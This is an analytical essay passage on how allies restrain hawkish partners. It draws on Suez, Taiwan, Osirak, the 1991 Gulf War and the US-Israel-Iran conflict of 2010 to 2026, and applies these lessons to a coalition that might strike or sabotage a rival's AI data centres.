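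Inspections would provide the best shared evidence, if the rival allowed them. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, recounts that in early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to verify a nuclear test ban, while the United States wanted seven. Seismologists couldn't always tell an underground test from an earthquake, and each inspection was also an opportunity to spy. Both numbers reflected how much uncertainty each government was willing to accept, not a technical calculation. That year's treaty left out underground tests.

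For AI, Daley describes an arrangement in which the United States and China would declare large training runs in advance. A joint secretariat would compare tamper-evident records with chip inventories and request access if something looked wrong. The inspected state would risk exposing its algorithms and its weak points. The accusing state, by asking to visit one particular building, would also reveal to its rival that somebody had been watching it, and perhaps who. If the rival believed its lead would be permanent, it would have little reason to admit inspectors.

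An attack can also end inspections. When Iran shut out the IAEA after the June 2025 strikes, the United States and Israel lost the one source of evidence about Iran's uranium that sceptical governments were likely to trust.

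## How patrons restrain allies that want to strike first

A government that can't talk a hawkish partner out of an attack may still be able to prevent the attack if the partner needs something from that government. The historian Paul Schroeder argued in 1976 that many alliances since 1815 had served to manage allies as well as to fight enemies. *Leashes or lemmings?* (Pressman, 2002) calls this practice alliance restraint, defined as one ally's diplomatic effort to keep another from starting or continuing a military policy. Pressman found that some states had formed alliances expressly to restrain the new ally.

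In *Powerplay*, Cha (2009) argues that after the Second World War the United States made separate pacts with South Korea, Taiwan and Japan, rather than a single large alliance as in Europe, partly because it feared entrapment by anticommunist dictators who might start wars to strengthen their position at home. It couldn't drop them, because it believed that if one small country fell to communism, its neighbours could follow. So it kept them close and dependent. South Korea's president, Syngman Rhee, wanted to reunify Korea by force. The United States promised to defend South Korea but kept Rhee's army under an American-led command.

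A patron can promise to defend an ally and still refuse it the means to attack. Glenn Snyder's alliance dilemma suggests that the promise would embolden the ally, but the refusal leaves it less able to strike first. Withholding weapons is easier in a pact between two countries than in a broad coalition, where a member refused by one partner can ask another. In the 1950s, for example, the United States was reluctant to arm Israel, but France sold it jets.

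### What a patron can use

A patron has several ways to hold an ally back, and they work at different times.

- It can withhold weapons, fuel, aircraft or intelligence that the attack requires. This works best before the attack, so the patron has to know what is coming.
- It can make money or arms conditional on good behaviour. This can work even after the fighting has started.
- It can demand a say in the decision, through a joint command or a promise to consult.
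- It can distance itself from the ally, in public or in a private message to the adversary. That may keep the patron out of the war, but it also tells the adversary that the ally is alone.
- It can offer substitute protection, by dealing with the danger itself so that the ally doesn't have to.
- It can threaten to leave the alliance. This would hurt the ally most, but the ally may not believe it, since the patron presumably had its own reasons for joining.

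### When restraint works

In the 2002 thesis, Pressman argued that to succeed, the restrainer must be able to help or hurt its ally, care enough to do so, and make this clear. In *Warring Friends* (2008), Pressman puts more weight on power. The stronger ally can usually prevail if it uses its power, but often it doesn't. Its ally may deceive it, its own leaders may disagree, other security problems may matter more, or it may have no alternative policy to offer.

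The book examines six American attempts to restrain Israel and counts three as successes, in 1973, 1977 and 1991. The three failures were over Israel's nuclear programme in the early 1960s, the 1967 war and the 1982 invasion of Lebanon. In October 1973, Prime Minister Golda Meir learned that Egypt and Syria were about to attack, but decided against striking first, largely because Israel would need American help afterwards. Six hand-picked cases can't show how often restraint works, but the United States was much stronger than Israel in all of them, so strength alone can't explain why half the attempts failed.

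*To Concede or to Resist?* (Fang, Johnson and Leeds, 2014) studies the question with a game-theoretic model and a statistical test. The model has three players: a challenger that makes a demand, a target that can concede or resist, and the target's ally. The alliance affects both how much the challenger demands and how the target responds. An ally that recommends settling can persuade the target to concede if the target values the alliance highly.

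A simplified version shows why. Suppose the target would lose c by conceding, W by fighting without its ally, and a further A if the alliance ended. If the ally will desert a target that ignores its advice, the target should concede whenever c is less than W + A.

The statistical analysis supported the model, which is evidence that allies can calm a crisis, although advice between allies is mostly private and researchers usually have to infer it from what they can observe. The evidence also concerns states that have to answer a demand, whereas a hawkish coalition member would be making one. If the same reasoning applies to a hawkish member, c becomes the harm it expects from letting the rival's AI project continue, which a frightened government might consider too great for any alliance to outweigh.

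### Four attempts compared

The United States was the patron in each of these cases.

| Case | What the ally wanted | What the patron did | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suez, 1956 | Britain and France wanted to retake the canal and depose Egypt's leader | Held back money and oil, and backed a UN demand for withdrawal | They attacked, then withdrew |
| Taiwan, 1950s and 1960s | To raid and eventually reconquer mainland China | Required consent, refused bombers and landing ships, offered smaller operations | Raids but no invasion |
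| Osirak, 1981 | Israel wanted to destroy an Iraqi reactor | Tried diplomacy beforehand and punished Israel briefly afterwards | Israel destroyed the reactor |
| Gulf War, 1991 | Israel wanted to attack missile launchers in Iraq | Refused military coordination, sent missile defences, hunted the launchers itself | Israel stayed out |

In July 1956, Egypt's leader, Gamal Abdel Nasser, nationalised the company that ran the Suez Canal. President Eisenhower spent three months looking for a diplomatic settlement. Origins' *The Suez Crisis (1956)* recounts that Britain and France meanwhile secretly arranged for Israel to invade Egypt and give them an excuse to intervene. Friends in the three governments assured American officials that no attack was imminent. The deception worked, so Washington could start applying pressure only after Israel invaded on 29 October.

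Britain was short of oil and dollars. Saboteurs had disabled the pipelines in Syria, and the Suez Canal was blocked. *Memorandum of a Conversation, Executive Office Building, Washington, November 4, 1956* (MacArthur, 1956) records that American officials nevertheless decided not to activate an emergency oil committee. They thought oil was one of their best sources of leverage and agreed to "play hard-to-get".

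Boughton (2001), in *Was Suez in 1956 the First Financial Crisis of the Twenty-First Century?*, explains that the Bank of England was selling its reserves to hold the pound at $2.80. Britain needed dollars before 4 December, when Harold Macmillan, the chancellor, would have to announce that reserves had fallen below $2 billion, which markets would read as a sign of devaluation. Britain had accepted a ceasefire on 6 November, and Macmillan thought that would be enough to get American help. But Treasury Secretary George Humphrey refused to help until the cabinet set a date for withdrawing British troops. On 3 December, Humphrey astonished the British envoys by proposing $1.3 billion in support from the International Monetary Fund. Washington had begun to relent on oil slightly earlier. In a telegram of 29 November, the State Department told London to expect an announcement the next day.

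The financial pressure was specific to Britain. According to Boughton, speculation hardly affected France or Israel, whose currencies were not convertible. France also withdrew soon, but Israel stayed in Sinai until March 1957. American pressure may not have been the only reason for the ceasefire, because the Soviet Union had just threatened London and Paris with weapons of mass destruction. The episode also did lasting damage to the alliance. It persuaded many French leaders that they couldn't rely on the United States, and France pressed on with its own nuclear bomb.

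**Taiwan.** Chiang Kai-shek's government had fled to Taiwan in 1949 and wanted to reconquer the mainland. It lacked the ships and aircraft, so Washington could refuse in advance. The State Department's *The China Area* lists a 1953 promise by Taiwan to consult the United States before any major offensive. The next year, Secretary of State John Foster Dulles negotiated a stronger promise. The draft in his *The Secretary of State to the Embassy in the Republic of China* made the use of force "a matter of joint agreement", except for emergency action that was clearly self-defence.

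The exception was soon in question, because Communist China was preparing new airfields across the strait. In *Telegram From the Secretary of State to the Embassy*, Dulles ruled that Taiwan could not bomb the airfields without American consent unless China used them to attack. He argued that an enemy's growing capability did not justify a strike, since Communist China could say the same about Taiwan's forces. A reluctant coalition member could make almost the same argument against striking a rival's data centres.

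In October 1958, Chiang publicly renounced force as the way to return to the mainland (The Harvard Crimson, 1958). But famine there convinced him that the time was right, and in 1961 Taiwan set up an office to plan an invasion. Taiwan also proposed parachuting in 200 to 300 men. The Americans suggested teams of 20, which Taiwan eventually declined as too small to be useful, according to a note to Kennedy's *Draft Message From President Kennedy to the Assistant Secretary of State*.

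Washington then used delay to restrain Taiwan. The State Department's *Memorandum to the Chief of the Central Intelligence Agency Station in Taipei* (1962) authorised planning for a single drop of up to 200 men, but the two transport aircraft would stay in the United States while their Taiwanese crews trained there for about six months. Taiwan would get the aircraft only if both governments agreed that the operation was feasible and timely.

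By August, Taiwan also wanted bombers and landing ships. In *Message From the Assistant Secretary of State for Far Eastern Affairs*, Harriman (1962) told the American ambassador to refuse them "under present circumstances" but not to make the refusal sound final. Harriman valued small drops mainly for containing and diverting pressure for larger ones. He was also willing to let Taiwan study what an invasion would involve, hoping Chiang would see how hard it would be.

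The United States also assured Beijing that it was not supporting Chiang. The State Department's *Telegram From the Embassy in Poland to the Department of State* reports that the Chinese envoy was unimpressed and held Washington responsible for everything Chiang did. A patron may gain little by distancing itself from an ally it still supplies with aircraft.

Chiang Kai-shek never invaded mainland China, but History News Network's *Taiwan's plan to take back mainland* reports that he offered to help the Americans in Vietnam in exchange for support, and kept preparing after Washington objected. American restraint worked because Taiwan couldn't send a large force across the strait by itself, which also makes it hard to say how much the diplomacy added.

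Israel attacked Iraq's Osirak nuclear reactor in June 1981 without telling the United States beforehand. It already had American F-16s and did not need American permission or help. Israel had complained about the reactor for years, and American diplomats had raised the matter with France and Italy, which were supplying Iraq, but the project continued. The United States therefore had no alternative to a strike to offer Israel.

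Afterwards, the Reagan administration voted for a UN resolution condemning the attack, held up deliveries of more F-16s for about two months and restricted Israel's access to satellite photographs. Israel could easily bear this in return for destroying a reactor it considered a mortal danger. A heavier penalty, threatened in advance, might have made Israel hesitate, but the United States had other uses for the alliance and didn't want to wreck it. Washington later faced the same problem over Iran's nuclear sites.

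In January 1991, during the Gulf War, Iraq began firing missiles at Israel, hoping to draw it into the war and drive Arab states out of the American-led coalition. Israel's government considered sending aircraft and commandos into western Iraq. The United States refused to provide the identification codes and flight corridor that would have kept Israeli and American aircraft from shooting at each other. Israel could still have sent its aircraft, but it would have risked fighting the United States, its protector.

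Washington also gave Israel reasons to wait. It sent Patriot missile batteries with American crews, passed on warnings of launches, and used its own aircraft and special forces to search for the launchers. Israel stayed out of the war although Iraq fired about 40 missiles at it. The American protection did more to keep Israel out than to stop the missiles. Later studies disputed whether the Patriots had destroyed many warheads and could not confirm that aircraft had destroyed any mobile launchers. The low death toll probably helped, since a missile that killed hundreds of people or carried gas could have made restraint impossible.

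### Could a patron stop a cyberattack?

A coalition member that wanted to bomb a distant data centre would probably need refuelling aircraft, satellite intelligence and protection against retaliation. A patron that supplied these could withhold them, as the United States withheld landing ships from Chiang. A cyberattack might need no heavy equipment, and its preparations are easier to hide, so the patron might learn of it only afterwards, as happened with the bombing of Osirak.

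The patron would still have some influence if the attackers relied on it for a way into the rival's network or for knowledge of which machines were training the dangerous model. But it would have to use that influence before sharing what the attackers needed. The United States could keep two transport aircraft at home until it agreed to an operation, but a patron couldn't take back hacking software that an ally had already copied.

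Advanced AI might give the patron another way to restrain an ally that depended on an American model to find weaknesses in the target's software, because the company that runs the model could cut off access. But in Barry's comparison, open-weight models were only six to seven months behind on hacking, so the ally could probably do the same work later with a model that nobody can switch off.

A delay of that length might restrain an ally that is unsure about the danger. But an ally that expects the rival to reach superintelligence within six months would see the patience Harriman recommended as a refusal, and might attack early with whatever forces it had.

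The patron could also threaten to withhold help after the attack, as the United States did to Britain in 1956. This threat may be weaker against an ally planning a cyberattack, because the ally may hope that nobody identifies it and that it will never need the help, whereas Britain could not hide its troops in Egypt. Substitute protection seems more promising, because it deals with the ally's reason for attacking. The patron might offer to sabotage the AI project in the ally's place or to negotiate inspections. But the ally would need to see that this was working. Israelis in 1991 could at least count the missiles that landed, while an ally worried about a secret AI project might have to take the patron's word.

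### When the strongest member is the hawk

In all four cases, the stronger ally wanted restraint. In an AI coalition, the United States might want to strike while its weaker partners want restraint. The partners couldn't threaten to cut off its money or weapons, though some could refuse to let it use bases on their territory.

Weaker allies have occasionally succeeded in restraining a stronger one. In 1954, the United States considered air strikes to save a French garrison under siege at Dien Bien Phu in Vietnam. Leaders in Congress wanted allies to take part, especially Britain, but Britain refused and the strikes never happened. Britain could not physically stop the strikes, but its participation mattered in Washington, where the leadership was already divided. Eisenhower had doubts of his own, so Britain's refusal may have had less influence than it seems. In 2003, a more determined administration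 invaded Iraq despite French and German objections.

Partners that make chips or chip-making machines have more leverage than Britain had, but withholding new chips would not stop the United States from carrying out an attack planned for next week with weapons it already owns. The suppliers would have to make the threat well before the crisis, and Washington would have to believe that they would carry it out against their own protector.

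Neither of the published coalition designs has a patron that could reliably restrain all the other members. In MIRI's design, the United States and China don't rely on each other for protection. Fear of the other's weapons might still deter each of them from striking, but neither could restrain the other by threatening to withdraw protection. The other design is a coalition of middle powers with no dominant member. They could make themselves somewhat dependent on each other, for example by keeping the intelligence in one country and the means of attack in another, so that no government could easily strike alone. But a hawkish member would have good reason to refuse, because any partner that became unwilling to attack could then prevent the strike by withholding its part.

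## Israel, the United States and Iran's nuclear sites, 2010 to 2026

In 2011 and 2012, the United States worked hard to stop Israel from bombing Iran's nuclear sites. In June 2025, the United States bombed three of them itself, nine days after Israel had attacked, and in February 2026 the two countries went to war with Iran together. Of all recent cases, this one looks most like what a restraint coalition might do. Israel felt more threatened, the United States had the better weapons, and both wanted to stop Iran's nuclear programme. They have no mutual defence treaty, so neither had formally promised to join the other's war.

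### The zone of immunity

In September 2009, President Obama revealed that Iran was building a uranium enrichment plant inside a mountain at Fordow, near Qom. Israeli aircraft could reach the plant but couldn't carry a bomb that would get through the rock. The United States was developing one, the 30,000-pound Massive Ordnance Penetrator, and had the B-2 bombers to deliver it.

Ehud Barak, Israel's defence minister, warned in November 2011 that Iran's nuclear programme would enter a "zone of immunity" within about nine months, after which Israel could no longer do it serious damage. American bombers could still destroy it long afterwards. *Restraining an Ally* (Sobelman, 2018) draws on interviews with senior officials from both countries to show how this difference in capability put the allies on different timetables. They also disagreed about what Iran had to do to cross the nuclear threshold.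 Israel thought Iran would cross it once it could build a bomb quickly whenever it chose and its sites were safe from Israeli attack, while Obama thought Iran would cross it only when it started building one.

The Obama administration wanted Israel to let the deadline pass and trust the United States to act later if necessary. Barak told Obama that no leader, Obama included, could commit himself a year or two ahead, because when the time came he would have to decide with American interests in mind. Israel feared abandonment, and nothing Obama said could have removed that fear entirely.

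Israel's choice depended on what it expected the United States to do, as an example with invented numbers illustrates. Suppose Israel sees a 40% chance that Iran will try to build a bomb once its sites are immune to Israeli attack, and counts a nuclear Iran as a loss of 100 and a war as a loss of 15. Let q be the chance that the United States would stop Iran later. The expected loss from waiting is then 40(1 − q). An Israeli attack with a 50% chance of success would halve that loss, so it is worthwhile only if 20(1 − q) is more than 15, which means q must be below 0.25. If q is 0.4, the attack reduces the expected loss by only 12, so Israel should wait.

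But if Israel expects its attack to draw in the United States and raise the chance of success to 90%, the attack saves 36 × 0.6, or 21.6, and Israel should attack. A patron that wants to restrain its ally must therefore persuade the ally that it will act later if it has to but won't join an attack now, and those two claims are hard to reconcile.

### The Israeli strike debates

Israeli media later reported that in 2010 Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu and Barak told the armed forces and Mossad, the foreign intelligence service, to prepare for a possible strike. The military chief, Gabi Ashkenazi, and Mossad's director, Meir Dagan, objected. In recordings broadcast in 2015, Barak said that Ashkenazi had not thought the military could carry out a strike. In 2011, by Barak's account, Ashkenazi's successor thought it could, but two senior ministers, Moshe Yaalon and Yuval Steinitz, backed out.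 In 2012, the timing clashed with a joint exercise that would have brought American troops to Israel. Barak had reason to blame others for the lack of a strike, so his account may be unfair to them.

While the ministers argued, Netanyahu and Barak let Washington believe an attack was close. In 2011, they ordered Mossad and the military to be ready within 15 days. American intelligence reportedly detected Israeli aircraft probing Iran's air defences, and Washington sent a second aircraft carrier to the region. Defense Secretary Leon Panetta asked for two weeks' notice of any strike. Barak refused to promise even 24 hours, but promised enough warning to protect American soldiers. Matthew Kroenig, a former Pentagon adviser quoted in Longreads' *Inside Israel's attempts to slow Iran's nuclear capabilities*, guessed that Israel would give an hour or two.

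Very few people knew whether Israel was bluffing. Tamir Pardo, who succeeded Dagan at Mossad, told Sobelman that if it was, at most two people knew. Some American officials suspected that Israel meant to start a war it couldn't finish. Michael Hayden, a former CIA director, said many in government would have seen an Israeli raid as an attempt to put the United States at war with Iran. Barak later said that a confidant of Netanyahu had approached him and suggested striking two weeks before the 2012 American election, when Obama would find it hard not to support Israel. Barak called this a political trap.

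### American warnings and assurances

The United States had already refused in 2008 to help Israel with a strike. President Bush would not approve one, and Defense Secretary Robert Gates advised against supplying the weapons Israel wanted, because doing so would have given a foreign power the initiative on vital American interests. Israel then flew more than a hundred aircraft to Greece and back. The fighters covered 862 nautical miles, and Gates noted that the enrichment plant at Natanz was 860 from the Israeli airfield.

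Obama's officials restrained Israel by both obstructing and reassuring it. They sent senior visitors every couple of weeks because they thought Israel would not attack while the vice president or the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff was on the way. They also watched Israeli airbases and kept track of moonless nights. General Martin Dempsey, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, said publicly that an Israeli attack would only delay Iran's nuclear program and that he did not want to be "complicit" in one. An Israeli newspaper reported that Washington had told Iran it would not support such an attack, provided Iran left American interests in the Gulf alone.

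Obama also said that he did not bluff about preventing an Iranian bomb, and Panetta showed Barak how well the new bunker-busting bomb worked. But when Netanyahu tried to bind the United States by demanding a public red line that would trigger American action, the administration refused because the president needed room to decide.

The scare faded in September 2012. Barak privately told Rahm Emanuel, a confidant of Obama, that he no longer favoured a strike, and Netanyahu told the UN that Iran would not reach the critical stage until the following spring or summer. Sobelman concludes that the United States, the stronger ally, prevailed, but that Israel got harsher sanctions on Iran in return. William Burns, then deputy secretary of state, thought the Israeli campaign had brought the sanctions forward by perhaps a year. Burns and other officials also used the threat of an Israeli attack to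 persuade China, Russia, India and European countries to cooperate.

The pressure had an effect Netanyahu did not want. Burns said that the growing risk of war made Washington more interested in secret talks with Iran. Those talks led to the 2015 nuclear deal.

This is good evidence that an ally can extract concessions by threatening to attack. It is weaker evidence that a patron can stop an ally determined to attack, because Israel's security chiefs opposed a strike and its leaders may never have intended one.

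### From exchanges of fire to war

For most of the next decade, Israel fought Iran's allies and sabotaged its nuclear programme but did not openly attack its nuclear sites. Israel and Iran began fighting each other directly in 2024.

| Date | Attacks | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | Israel bombed Iran's consulate in Damascus, killing senior officers | Iran fired more than 300 drones and missiles at Israel, which hit an air-defence site near Isfahan in reply |
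| October 2024 | Iran fired about 180 ballistic missiles after Israel killed the leaders of Hamas and Hezbollah | Israel struck air defences and missile factories |
| June 2025 | Israel attacked nuclear sites, missile launchers, commanders and scientists, and American bombers joined on 22 June | Iran fired hundreds of missiles at Israel and 14 at an American base in Qatar |
| February 2026 onwards | The United States and Israel killed Iran's supreme leader and attacked military and nuclear sites | Iran attacked Israel, American bases and Gulf states, and blocked the Strait of Hormuz |

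The United States helped shoot down Iranian missiles in 2024 but stayed out of Israel's attacks. In April, President Biden told Netanyahu that American forces would not take part in a counterattack. In October, Biden urged Israel to leave nuclear and oil sites alone and sent an American missile-defence battery. Israel largely complied. Much as in 1991, the United States gave Israel protection in exchange for restraint, but Israel still destroyed many of the defences that would have protected Iran's nuclear sites from a later attack.

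The Times of Israel reports that Israel started planning that attack in December 2024, after it had crippled Hezbollah and the fall of Syria's government had opened an air route to Iran. This reversed the problem of 2011. Israel still couldn't destroy Fordow, but the other targets had become easier to hit, and Iran would presumably repair its defences eventually.

### How the United States joined in June 2025

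In February 2025, Netanyahu briefed Trump on Iran's nuclear programme at the White House. Trump gave Israel secret intelligence support but chose not to join an attack or forbid one. By late May, according to Ynet, American intelligence agencies had concluded that Netanyahu might attack even without American help. According to The Hill, Trump had hoped to talk him out of attacking but came to accept it. Hours before the attack on 13 June, Trump told reporters that an attack could "blow" the nuclear talks, though it might also help them.

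Israel bombed Natanz and Isfahan and killed several of Iran's top commanders and nuclear scientists. Trump kept some distance at first, but within days moved towards joining the attack, according to The New York Times' *Shifting views and misdirection* (2025). On 19 June, the White House announced that Trump would decide within two weeks. An adviser quoted in Axios' *It was a headfake* (2025) said Trump already knew what he wanted and was buying time. Axios' *At Trump's request, Israel cleared way for U.S. bombers in Iran* (2025) reports that Israel spent the final 48 hours before the American bombing destroying Iranian air defences at American request.

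On 22 June, seven B-2s dropped 14 of the giant bombs on Fordow and Natanz, and a submarine fired cruise missiles at Isfahan. The damage was severe, but governments disagreed about how long it would delay Iran's nuclear program. Iran gave warning before it fired at the base in Qatar, which the Americans had largely evacuated. A ceasefire began on 24 June.

The United States could probably have stayed out of the war, since Iran had fired at Israel for nine days without attacking American bases. That fits poorly with the idea that Israel forced it to join. But Israel had changed Trump's options by doing the most dangerous work and leaving intact the one important site that only American bombs could destroy. Trump would never have started the war, but it now seemed that he could finish it in a single night.

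### The decision of February 2026

In December 2025, Netanyahu asked Trump to approve Israeli strikes on Iran's missile sites. Before Israel was ready, Iran began killing protesters, and Trump threatened to intervene. Mazzetti, Barnes and colleagues report in *All the President's men* that on 14 January Netanyahu asked Trump to wait because Israel needed more interceptors. Over the following weeks, American carriers, bombers and air defences moved into the region while Trump's envoys negotiated with Iran.

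The Irish Times' *Netanyahu persuaded, Vance raised concerns* (2026) describes how Netanyahu made his case in the White House Situation Room on 11 February. The Israelis predicted that Iran's missile programme could be destroyed within weeks, that Iran would be too weak to close the Strait of Hormuz, and that a popular uprising might follow. Netanyahu also argued that delay would let Iran build more missiles and create a "shield of immunity" around its nuclear programme.

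The argument about Iran's missiles was a new version of Barak's argument about its bunkers. The bunkers had threatened only Israel's ability to attack, but a large missile force threatened both Israel and the United States, because Iran could build missiles faster and more cheaply than the Americans could build interceptors. The two allies' deadlines for acting were therefore closer together than before.

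American analysts took one night to assess the plan. They thought the United States and Israel could kill the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and cripple Iran's forces, but considered an uprising and a new secular government unrealistic. General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, told Trump that the Israelis habitually oversold their plans because they knew they needed American help. Vice President JD Vance opposed the war outright, but nobody else in Trump's inner circle tried very hard to stop it. At the last meeting, on 26 February, the White House counsel advised that if Israel was going to attack regardless, the United States should too. Trump gave the order the next day.

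The date of the attack depended on intelligence that Khamenei would be meeting other leaders above ground. Accounts differ on its source. Mazzetti and colleagues credit the CIA, while *The Problem With the Idea That Netanyahu Made Trump Attack Iran* (Kurtzer and Miller, 2026) describes Netanyahu passing it to Trump by telephone on 23 February. The attack on 28 February killed Khamenei and many other officials.

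### What the war has achieved

Iran's government survived under Khamenei's son Mojtaba, and its forces did most of what the Israelis had said Iran couldn't do. They attacked American bases and Gulf states, and their blockade of the Strait of Hormuz caused the largest disruption of oil supplies on record. In *Six months into Iran war, nuclear threat remains, Hormuz is disrupted*, Ben Ari (2026) wrote that the nuclear programme was unresolved and that American weapons stocks were running down, as Caine had warned. The Pentagon put the military cost at $48.3 billion by November.

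A ceasefire began on 8 April, and the Americans imposed a naval blockade after talks failed. On 7 June, Israel attacked a petrochemical plant and targets in Tehran. According to Axios' *Behind the scenes* (2026), Trump complained that Israel had given very late notice, but said he had eventually got the attack limited. American forces helped intercept the missiles that Iran fired in return but took no part in Israel's strikes.

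Ten days later, the United States and Iran signed a memorandum to end the war. The ceasefire collapsed on 8 July, and the memorandum expired on 17 August with no permanent deal, as Scripps News' *US-Iran 60-day ceasefire agreement expires with no permanent deal in sight* (2026) reports.

In early December, the two countries were still exchanging strikes, though far fewer than in the spring, according to ABC News' *Iran live updates* (2026). The American blockade was in force and commercial ships in the strait were still under attack. CBS News' *Iran doubles down on demands to end war* quotes Trump as saying it would "make sense" for Israel to resume strikes once it had a new government, whereas in 2012 American officials had flown to Israel every two weeks to prevent an Israeli strike on Iran.

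### Was the United States entrapped?

The best evidence for entrapment came from Marco Rubio, the American secretary of state, who told reporters on 2 March, "We knew that there was going to be an Israeli action." He said the United States struck first to reduce its losses, because Iran would have responded by attacking American forces. According to AFP's *Rubio says Israel's strike plan triggered US attack on Iran* (2026), he added that Iranian commanders had orders to hit American forces automatically. Trump had earlier given Tucker Carlson, a commentator who opposed the war, the impression that he had no choice but to join an Israeli strike.

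Jan (2026), in *A Blank Check for Israel and the War with Iran*, compares US support for Israel to Germany's unconditional support for Austria-Hungary in 1914. Jan argues that an ally sure of support can decide when the war starts, leaving its patron to decide only how to enter it, but does not claim that Israel manipulated anyone. If Jan is right, the war is an exception to the American record, because RAND's 2021 review of that record found no case of entrapment in war. The Strategist's *How allies pull the US toward nuclear conflict* (2025) described the June 2025 war as chain-ganging and reported that the scholars Jonathan Kirshner and Daryl Press agreed that Israel had dragged the United States in. But a state is chain-ganged when it could not survive its ally's defeat, and Israel was winning when the American B-2 bombers arrived.

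Rubio's explanation also leaves out why Washington couldn't tell Israel not to attack. Netanyahu had asked for approval in December and needed American interceptors. Jan accepts that the United States had the means to restrain Israel and lacked only the political will. That makes the war look less like entrapment by an ally than like what Betts called self-entrapment.

### Did it join for its own reasons?

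The day after Rubio's remarks, Trump and his officials hurried to correct the impression that Israel had made the decision, as Bruneau (2026) recounts in *Trump insists he struck Iran on his own terms*. Both men had reasons to favour their own accounts. Rubio needed a legal justification, which Just Security identifies as anticipatory self-defence, and Trump had to calm supporters who were furious at the thought of fighting Israel's war. Axios' *Rubio's war remarks blow open MAGA elites' Israel split* (2026) describes their anger.

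Kurtzer, a former American ambassador to Israel, and Miller argue that Netanyahu may have set the timing of the war but that Trump was probably heading for it anyway. The capture of Venezuela's president in January had made Trump confident, and he believed the risks he had taken earlier over Iran had done him little harm. Air Force Times' *Trump approved Iran operation after Netanyahu argued for joint killing of Khamenei* reports that Trump had been thinking about a strike since talks stalled in spring 2025. Saudi Arabia's crown prince also privately urged him to attack while publicly supporting diplomacy, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

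Officials told congressional staff that they had seen no sign of Iran preparing to strike first. This supports the view of Naysan Rafati of the International Crisis Group, quoted in Fortune (2026), that opportunity had mattered at least as much as any threat. It doesn't contradict Rubio, who was talking about Iran's response to an Israeli attack.

The telephone call of 14 January may be the most useful single piece of evidence, because an ally trying to drag its patron into war would be unlikely to ask it to slow down. Netanyahu might only have wanted a bigger war later, but Trump was ready to use force when Israel was not.

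### Did it use Israel's threat as leverage?

American officials say they used the possibility of an Israeli strike as leverage in 2011 and 2012. Daniel Shapiro, then US ambassador to Israel, recalled that Chinese officials listened intently when Americans raised it. Gary Samore, who advised Obama, said the threat had helped. The Americans also feared such a strike themselves, which shows that a government can use an ally's threat as leverage and still fear entrapment.

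Trump's remark in June 2025 that an attack might help the talks suggests a similar idea, but he seems to have reached it after failing to dissuade Netanyahu. There is less evidence for this explanation in 2026. Trump did consider a limited strike to push Iran into concessions, and one of his envoys wondered aloud why so much naval power had not made Iran give in. But by then the United States was applying the pressure itself, and the negotiations gave it time to move its forces. Jacobin (2026) cites a Washington Post report that Netanyahu pressured Trump by threatening to go to war alone.

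### What would settle the question

If the United States was entrapped, Israeli records should show a decision to attack in early 2026 even if Washington refused to help, and American records should show that Trump would otherwise have stayed out. An Israeli plan that depended on American tankers, interceptors or consent would count heavily against entrapment, as would American attack orders that predated Israel's plans. The best evidence of leverage would be an offer, in the messages Oman carried to Iran, to hold Israel back in return for concessions, together with proof that Trump was prepared to do it.

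Public evidence so far suggests that Israel started the June 2025 war and the United States chose to join because Israel had made joining low-risk. Israel influenced the timing of the February 2026 war and probably how ambitious its goals were, but Trump already wanted that war. The German Marshall Fund's *The US-Israeli War Alliance Under Pressure* argues that the allies' objectives then diverged, which is easier to understand if each had entered for its own reasons.

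### What carries over to AI

A coalition that enforces limits on AI could easily repeat the quarrel of 2011. Suppose a smaller member can disrupt a rival's training run only by hacking, and learns that the rival will soon move the work to an isolated network. A patron with long-range missiles could wait, because it could still strike after the move, but the smaller member would have to attack now or depend on the patron. The patron would also have a harder time reassuring its ally than Obama did, because it would be promising to bomb a nuclear-armed country.

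The smaller member might also exaggerate the deadline. Barak's nine months ran out in 2012, and Iran still had no bomb when Israel attacked in 2025. Barak was right that Israel would need American help to destroy Fordow, but losing the ability to destroy it alone mattered less than he had feared, at least for 13 years. If AI progress is as fast as some strategists expect, a coalition could not count on having 13 years.

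The United States had leverage over Israel because Israel lacked bombs that could reach Iran's most deeply buried nuclear sites. It might not have the same leverage over a partner worried about AI. Most data centres are above ground, where ordinary missiles can destroy them, so a hawkish member with its own missiles may not need anything that only the patron can supply. A rival could bury its most important data centre, but that would be slow and expensive.

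The allies also had decades of inspections to draw on when they argued about Iran. They could agree on roughly how much uranium Iran had and where Fordow was, and Barak could estimate when the window for a strike would close by watching what Iran was building. Nobody inspects AI laboratories in this way, so partners in an AI coalition might disagree about whether there was a window for acting at all.

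The target matters most. By 2025, Iran had lost much of its air defence, its strongest ally in Lebanon was crippled, and it had no nuclear weapons, so joining Israel's war seemed to carry little risk. Even so, the war blocked the Strait of Hormuz for months and used up American weapons faster than factories could replace them. China could do far more damage, so if an ally planned to attack Chinese data centres, the United States would have much less reason to join in and much more reason to stop the ally beforehand. If Washington failed to stop the attack, acting on Rubio's argument for striking before the retaliation arrived would be far more dangerous, because China could retaliate with nuclear weapons.

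## Covert sabotage as a substitute for open attack

Bombing a nuclear-armed rival's data centres could start a war that most of a coalition doesn't want, but telling a frightened ally to do nothing may lead it to attack alone. Secret sabotage might avoid both outcomes. It would slow the rival's project and give the frightened ally a reason to wait. The other partners could deny involvement, and the rival could treat the damage as an accident, or pretend to, to avoid having to retaliate.

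Covert sabotage can substitute for open attack only if the hawkish member knows about it and thinks it is succeeding, while the rival does not know, or can act as if it didn't. *Clandestine Distortion and Sanctions* (Vićić, Davis and Mehta 2025) explains that American officials distinguish covert operations, which hide the sponsor, from clandestine ones, which hide the operation itself. The Stuxnet worm began as a clandestine operation against Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz. It became merely covert when outsiders found the worm in 2010, and two years later American officials were describing it to a reporter.

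### Why the United States brought Israel in

*Obama Order Sped Up Wave of Cyberattacks Against Iran* (Sanger, 2012) reports that President Bush had few good options for dealing with Iran in 2006. Vice President Dick Cheney wanted him to consider bombing, but reviews of the military options concluded that an attack would inflame the region and might not work. Bush's officials proposed a computer worm that would make centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium, destroy themselves.

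The National Security Agency built the worm with an Israeli military unit that had the technical skill and knew a great deal about Natanz. Several officials told Sanger that the partnership was also meant to dissuade Israel from bombing Iran. They thought Israel would believe in the sabotage only if it took part in every aspect of it. President Obama continued the programme partly because he feared that if it failed, Israel might attack before sanctions and diplomacy had time to work.

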